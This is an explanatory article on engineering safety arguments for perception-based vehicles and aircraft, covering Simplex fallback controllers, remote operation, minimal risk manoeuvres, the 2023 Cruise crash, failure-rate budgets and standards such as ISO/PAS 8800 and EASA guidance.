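A weak safety controller can recover from few states, so the module has to switch to it early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by providing several safety controllers to choose from. In the car example, a second controller might swerve. Moving 2.5 metres sideways at an acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.6 seconds, or 40 metres of road. The car could then recover at distances between 40 and 62.5 metres, where braking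 alone would fail, but only if the next lane is really empty.

Returning control is harder than taking it away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional design, the safety controller stays in charge forever after a switch. A robotaxi that did this after every false alarm would be of little use. But if it switched back too soon, the fault that caused the alarm might still be there.

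### When both controllers rely on the same perception

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module work correctly, because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A perception error can defeat the design even when all three parts work. If the detector misses a stopped car, the decision module calculates that the road is clear and doesn't switch to the safety controller. Even if it did switch, the safety controller would receive the same empty list of objects and wouldn't brake.

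Bansal and colleagues therefore give the safety side its own perception. It uses an older lidar algorithm that compares vertically adjacent beams. On flat ground, the line from one reflection to the next is almost level, while on the back of a car it is steep. If the angle changes by more than a threshold, the algorithm reports an obstacle without recognising what it is. The algorithm is simple enough that the researchers can calculate, for each distance, the height above which it always detects an obstacle. The car brakes if the algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural detector has missed and that could collide with the car before it stops.

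The guarantee holds only up to a certain speed, which is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for a 0.75-metre-tall obstacle and a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s². This corresponds to a guaranteed detection range of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 metres. With more moderate braking at 5 m/s², the limit would fall to about 52 km/h.

To test the design, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the neural detector's output in a simulator. Below the speed limit, outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start of the run. Above it, there were more collisions than with immediate braking. On recordings from 16 real drives in clear weather, the lidar algorithm missed none of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers reached that result after checking 163 apparent misses by hand and attributing them to loose labels or to one vehicle that the algorithm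 had split into several boxes. If all 7,565 obstacles were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the miss probability at about 0.04%, but the real bound is higher because obstacles from only 16 drives are far from independent.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, or those moving away. Fog shortens the lidar's range and lowers the speed limit, and a surface that absorbs nearly all laser light can defeat the algorithm. The override also ends as soon as the neural detector reports the obstacle, even if the complex controller then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving into other traffic, and that the safety side can't determine which is worse.

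### Handing control to a person

A person can often make sense of a scene that the software can't, but a driver needs the full warning-time budget to take over. A car without a driver has to rely on a remote operator, who starts out knowing even less about the situation. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the operator's tasks after a privately owned automated car has stopped. The operator has to find out why it stopped, assess the situation inside and around it, check that the cause has gone, and then approve or plan a way back into traffic.

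The operator relies mainly on the car's own sensors, so if fog or glare has blinded the cameras, the operator sees the same fog or glare on a screen. Kröger and Brettin also expect errors because the operator may have had little to do for hours before a sudden emergency, and may be responsible for several cars at once. They think these errors may become rarer with experience.

Driving the car remotely adds a delay. The video image and the operator's command might together take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. If the connection breaks during the manoeuvre, the car may end up in a worse place than where it started. Switzerland avoids this by allowing only a driver at the scene to move a stopped car that can't move itself. In Germany, the operator can suggest an alternative manoeuvre, which the car carries out if its own system accepts it.

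### Minimal risk conditions

If nobody can take over, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin define this condition as the state with the least risk available at that moment, so it may still be dangerous. On a motorway without a shoulder, it may be a stop in a traffic lane.

The safest places to stop usually require the most perception. A car can stop in its lane with almost no perception, but to reach the shoulder it has to detect where the shoulder is and whether anyone is standing there. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car also has to keep driving during the manoeuvre. A gentle stop from 90 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 12.5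 seconds and 156 metres, so the system needs enough working perception, or a recent enough memory of the road, to cover that distance.

Stopped vehicles have caused problems for other people, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in one neighbourhood's narrow streets and blocked traffic. In Austin, several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked the road, including a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it. Perception errors didn't cause all of these stops, and a collection of reports can't show how often stopping does harm.

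Resuming the drive is also risky. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find no detailed rules for what happens next, for instance when a car that has recovered on the shoulder has to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. They suggest limiting the operational design domain to places where the car could end its manoeuvre at acceptable risk. A car might then have to avoid a long tunnel without a shoulder, even if it could normally drive through it easily.

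### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
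| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find it already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). The engineering firm Exponent found that the system had pulled over because it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency. The car's perception had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact, even though one of its side cameras showed her legs throughout. The software then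 relied on that same perception to choose its fallback.

The robotaxi's best response would have been to stay where it was. It would have blocked a lane on a street with a 25 mph limit, but it wouldn't have dragged the pedestrian. Handing the decision to the remote staff could also have worked, because they received a video of the collision within seconds and saw her on the bonnet. But the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least the remote staff's approval to move.

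The degraded mode limited the harm, because without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A spinning wheel triggered the mode, so it didn't depend on the car recognising a pedestrian. A rule that a car must never move after a collision could be dangerous in other places, such as on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane, but on this street even a ten-second wait would have had little downside.

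### Why an aircraft on approach cannot simply stop

An aeroplane needs air flowing over its wings to stay up. At the same wing angle, lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, so an aeroplane that slowed from 70 to 35 metres per second would have a quarter of the lift. Pilots can make up for some lost speed by raising the nose, but beyond a certain angle the airflow separates from the wing and the aeroplane stalls.

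If the runway detector fails during an approach, a crew that can see the runway can land by eye. Otherwise they go around, adding thrust and climbing away before trying again or flying to another airport. A go-around doesn't require the runway detector, because other instruments supply airspeed, height and attitude. This avoids the weakness of the Cruise car's fallback, which depended on the perception that had failed.

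A go-around, like a Simplex switch, has to start early enough to work. On a typical 3° approach at 70 m/s, an aeroplane descends 3.7 metres per second, so at a height of 60 metres it has about 16 seconds until touchdown. If the monitor and the pilot together take 4 seconds to respond, the aeroplane descends another 15 metres before the pilot begins the climb, and jet engines may need several more seconds to reach full thrust. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the detector's operating domain extended to about 150 metres from the runway. At that distance, an aeroplane on a 3° path is about 8 metres up and 2 seconds from the ground, which is too late for a go-around to prevent touchdown.

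Automatic systems in aeroplanes also keep the aircraft flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents military jets from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for an air taxi that lands vertically. If a simple lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural detector has missed, the air taxi halts and hovers. As with a car, it can stop in time only if the detection range exceeds the stopping distance. By the paper's simplified formula, a lidar with beams 1° apart always detects an obstacle from 28.6 metres away if all the obstacle's sides measure at least 1 metre. Ignoring computing delays, the air taxi can then descend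 at up to 10.7 m/s if it can decelerate at 2 m/s², but at only 7.6 m/s if wind halves that deceleration.

In the proposed design, the flight controller reports the currently available deceleration, so the air taxi can descend faster in calm air than it could under a fixed limit, which would have to be set for the worst wind. Unlike a car on the hard shoulder, an air taxi can't wait for long, because hovering uses a lot of energy. It also needs enough charge left to reach another landing site if the obstacle doesn't move.

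## Combining the measures into a safety argument

To estimate the risk that remains once operating limits, monitors and redundant sensors work together, developers extend the failure-rate formula with the probability that each of these measures fails to stop an error:

failures per hour = sum over conditions of (encounters per hour × probability that perception fails × probability that the monitor lets the car continue × probability that the second channel fails too)

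Each probability has to apply to the cases that remain after the earlier factors. The last one, for example, is the share of the detector's errors that the second channel also makes in that weather.

### The fog example with all its measures

In the fog example, perception alone fails 10^-5 times per hour in clear weather and 10^-4 times per hour in fog. Suppose an ODD monitor keeps the car out of 95% of fog encounters. A second channel fails in 10% of the remaining clear-weather errors and 50% of the remaining fog errors. Then

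clear weather: 10 × 10^-6 × 0.10 = 10^-6

fog: 0.1 × 10^-3 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5 × 10^-6

total: 3.5 × 10^-6 failures per hour

That is one failure in about 286,000 hours, compared with one in 9,000 without the measures.

If the second channel is a lidar that fog also blinds, it may fail in every fog error, which would double the fog term and raise the total to 6 × 10^-6 failures per hour. The channel's average failure probability over all encounters would rise only from 10.4% to 10.9%, because 99% of encounters are in clear weather. A developer who applied 10.9% to every error would calculate 1.6 × 10^-6 failures per hour, about a quarter of the correct figure.

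The monitor's 95% requires the same care, because it is a share of fog encounters and the formula uses a share of fog errors. Suppose the 5% of fog encounters that the monitor misses are mostly sudden, dense fog banks, and a quarter of all fog errors happen during those encounters. With the original second channel, the fog term is then 10^-4 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 1.25 × 10^-5, and the total is nearly four times the first estimate.

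The measures can also cause harm. Suppose that in every 100 hours the car has to leave the road once because of fog and once because of a false alarm, and that one such manoeuvre in 10,000 goes wrong. This adds 0.02 × 10^-4 = 2 × 10^-6 failures per hour, for a total of 5.5 × 10^-6. A more sensitive monitor might exclude 99% of fog encounters but raise five false alarms in 100 hours. It would prevent 2 × 10^-6 failures per hour in fog but add 4 × 10^-6 from needless manoeuvres, so the car would be less safe.

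### From a vehicle target to requirements on a detector

In a safety case, developers turn each number in such a calculation into a requirement on one part of the system and attach evidence that the part meets it. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates this for stop signs with a worked example of a traffic-sign detector.

The argument starts with the permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but as an invented example, a limit of 0.01 misses per 1,000 miles, with 200 signs over that distance, would allow the car to miss one sign in 20,000.

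The camera records each sign in many frames, so the detector doesn't have to find it in all of them. The system's architect decides how many detections the decision software needs, and how far from the sign it needs them, for the car to stop comfortably. Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector:

- It finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
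- It reports a stop sign where there is none in at most 1% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the likeliest reading.)
- It places a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures make sense only alongside requirements for the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a 1% rate of false detections means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software therefore has to wait for several detections or check the car's location against the locations of known signs.

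A detector can also meet the 95% requirement while missing some signs entirely. At 15 m/s, a car covers the last 80 metres in about 53 frames, so a detector that misses 5% of frames at random will still find practically every sign. But a detector that finds most signs in every frame and never finds the faded 5% also meets the requirement, and it misses one sign in 20 instead of one in 20,000. Developers would need a further limit on the number of signs missed entirely, or on the longest run of missed frames.

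Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single one that engineers can use in training, an mAP of at least 0.90. Developers have to justify this figure by showing how the overlap between boxes (IoU) relates to distance in metres, which is difficult. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, an IoU threshold of 0.5 means a correctly sized box can be at most 0.25 metres to the side, which is much stricter than the 1.2-metre limit. But the same threshold also allows a centred box with twice the correct area. Software that estimated distance from the size of that box would place a sign 80 metres away at 57 metres.

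The detector must reach the same mAP across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 cases across 43 types of sign. The dataset has only about 52,000 images, although some combinations can't occur. The images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that British roads don't have. It also added synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain.

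People who hadn't worked on the model put together the images for the final tests. With artificial haze used in place of fog, the chosen model kept an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the team responsible for the whole system. That team might decide, as Hawkins suggests, that the vehicle should operate only up to a certain level of fog. It would first have to find out how many metres of visibility correspond to a haze strength of 0.5, because an ODD monitor can't measure artificial haze on a road.

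### Guidance from EASA and ISO/IEC

Hawkins works down from the vehicle to the model. In Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA also works upwards from the model's measured performance to a failure probability:

1. Put a margin on each performance metric, to allow for the difference between test data and operation.
2. Convert the metric and its margin into a probability that the model fails.
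3. Calculate how later processing, such as a tracker, changes that probability.
4. Find the parts of the operating domain where errors are high, and respond with operating limits or changes to the architecture.
5. Derive the safety requirements from the results.

The margin can be a large part of the result. For a finished model tested on n independent images, one standard margin at 95% confidence is √(3/(2n)). With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured miss rate of 2% gives an upper bound of 3.2%. A margin of 0.01 percentage points would require 150 million images. If the margins are too large, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the system around the model. The bounds behind these margins cover only the average error over all inputs, so developers need the fourth step to find a weakness that occurs only in fog.

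EASA is stricter than Hawkins about redundancy. When a design relies on independent items, EASA requires developers to verify the expected improvement, for example by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated.

EASA has since published a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026, and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present (EASA, 2026). The agency had already proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments on these closed in March, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

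ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers all industries and classifies AI by its role in a safety-related system. A detector whose output can make a car brake automatically would be at level A1. A learned monitor that only supplies diagnostic information would be at A2, and AI that developers use only as an offline tool is at B1 or B2. Level C covers AI with an indirect effect on a safety function, and level D covers AI that is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

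The architectures in TR 5469 correspond to measures described earlier. One detects a problem and switches to another channel, as in the Simplex design. Another uses a supervision function to keep the AI's behaviour within fixed limits, and a third uses redundant, diverse models. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes these options without requiring any of them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part of a planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements, including on architectures. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments on it closed in April 2026.

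### Perception components rated as ordinary

Developers can allocate requirements only to components they have recognised as relevant to safety. ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Together, these ratings give either one of four safety integrity levels, A to D, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers wrongly assume QM components are also free of perception hazards.

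The abstract mentions case studies, but the paper presents only one, about a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, outside the feature's operating domain. The perception system wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then plans a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

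Abbaspour and colleagues rate this as S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable), which gives QM. They also justify the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. But a driver may not know the conditions for safe activation, especially when the car offers the feature. The rating is also sensitive to exposure, since E3 would give level A.

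Under ISO 21448, only severity and controllability determine whether a residual risk needs further assessment. Both are above zero here, so this risk needs it even though the component keeps its QM rating. Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, without measuring it, that the risk exceeds the acceptable level, and derive requirements for the location component. The example shows that a hazard can remain even when a component is rated QM, but not how often this happens or how dangerous the hazard is.

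Some of these requirements also show how easily numbers in a safety case can conflict. The component must classify the car's location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It updates its confidence at least five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 180 errors an hour, which is 1,800 times the limit of one in ten hours. Another requirement makes the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its position estimate drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. Slowing that much on a motorway could itself cause a crash. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept, so developers shouldn't copy its values.

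### The dispute over quantified claims

Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to compare such requirements with a target for the whole feature, for example at most 10^-6 undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is 10^-3 per kilometre. To meet the target, the other conditions for a crash, such as the driver accepting the offer and failing to correct the steering, would have to reduce the rate a thousandfold. The main argument for a quantified budget is that it shows how much the safety case relies on the driver, which makes that assumption testable.

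Critics object that developers can't estimate rare, dependent failures well enough to fill in the budget. Butler and Finelli raised this objection about life-critical software, and the fog example illustrates it. To show with 95% confidence that the second channel fails in at most 10% of the detector's clear-weather errors, developers need 29 such errors, all caught by the second channel. At 10^-5 errors per hour, collecting them would take about 2.9 million hours. Showing at the same confidence that the complete system meets its total of 3.5 × 10^-6 per hour would take about 860,000 hours of testing without a failure. Dividing the claim into parts therefore saves no road testing here, unless developers can find the detector's errors faster, for instance in recordings from other vehicles.

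ISO/PAS 8800 states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an "acceptably low level of residual risk" with AI, as quoted in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025). It instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project.

#### Conservative bounds

Developers can answer the critics by claiming only what the evidence supports. If they give the second channel no credit, the remaining failure rate in the fog example is 1.5 × 10^-5 per hour, however strongly the two channels' errors depend on each other. Five independent fog errors, all caught by the second channel, are enough to support the 50% figure for fog. With credit for fog alone, the claimed rate falls to 1.25 × 10^-5 per hour, or one failure in 80,000 hours. This is 3.6 times the original estimate, but developers can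 defend it without the 29 clear-weather errors.

Developers also have to allow for the chance that any one of the estimates is wrong, as they do when they test many conditions separately. The example contains five probabilities: two for the detector, one for the monitor and two for the second channel. For 95% confidence that all five bounds hold, each bound needs 99% confidence, which requires about 4.6/p encounters without a failure instead of 3/p.

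Doubt affects extreme claims far more than modest ones. Suppose developers are 99% sure that the second channel fails in at most 10% of errors, and accept that it might otherwise fail in all of them. The cautious figure is

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.11

which hardly changes the result. Now suppose they are 99% sure that the detector fails in at most 10^-6 of clear-weather encounters, and accept that the true figure might otherwise be 10^-3:

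0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

The remaining 1% of doubt makes the figure eleven times worse. A safety case that combines several modest claims is therefore easier to defend than one that relies on a single very low number, provided the developers have evidence for how the measures fail together.

#### Field monitoring

Developers can also keep testing the estimate after release. EASA asks them to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, so that they can tell from in-service data when a design assumption no longer holds.

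Suppose a fleet drives 4 million hours a year. At 3.5 × 10^-6 failures per hour, its operator should expect 14 failures a year. If the operator starts a review when the year's count reaches 21, the chance of a needless review is about 5% in any year. If the second channel in fact fails in every fog error, the expected count is 24, and the chance that the problem triggers a review in the first year is about 76%.

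Monitoring works for a rate of this size, but it relies on failures that happen on public roads. Detector errors that the second channel catches give an earlier indication. This fleet should have about 60 detector errors a year in the encounters that the monitor allows, and the second channel should catch 46 of them. Comparing the channels won't reveal the other 14. The operator has to find those through crashes, near misses or a later review of recordings, so a low count of them may only mean that the operator didn't look for them.

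Such a budget can't prove a very low failure rate before release, as critics point out. It is still worth writing down because it shows which assumptions matter most and gives the operator something to check later.

### When the argument no longer holds

A new operating area can invalidate the result even if the vehicle stays the same. If the fleet expands to a region with four times as many fog encounters, the fog term rises from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 and the total roughly triples.

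Software updates cause a less obvious problem, because the second channel's 10% applies only to the errors of one particular detector. Suppose an update removes 90% of the detector's clear-weather errors, all of them ones the second channel used to catch. The second channel misses all the errors that remain, so the clear-weather term stays at 10^-6, but a developer who kept the old 10% would claim 10^-7.

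According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to have a modified AI system approved again before they release it. This is a heavy demand if, as Joyce and colleagues expect, the time between model updates shrinks from years to months or even weeks. Developers can reduce the work by identifying which numbers a change affects:

| Event | What developers need to check again |
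|---|---|
| A retrained detector | Its failure probabilities, the share of its errors that the second channel catches, and monitors that use its internal values |
| A new camera or mounting position | All of the above, and the monitor's thresholds for glare and fog |
| A new region or season | How often each condition occurs, and whether the list of conditions is complete |
| A failure with an unlisted trigger | The list of conditions and the operating limits |
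| Both channels missing the same object | The second channel's failure probability in that condition |
| More failures than the threshold allows | The whole calculation |

Some events should trigger a review even if they happen only once. The robotaxi stranded in Atlanta, for example, disproved the assumption that a flood warning would arrive before the water. A near miss can be just as informative as a crash if the car avoided harm only because the next lane happened to be empty.

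Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first may not reveal even a large increase in the failure rate. If 5% of the example fleet runs a new version for a month, it drives about 17,000 hours. Even if the new version fails ten times as often as the old one, there is a 56% chance of no failures that month. To detect a higher failure rate before the full release, developers need more frequent signals, such as disagreements between the channels or the new detector's results on recordings of past failures.
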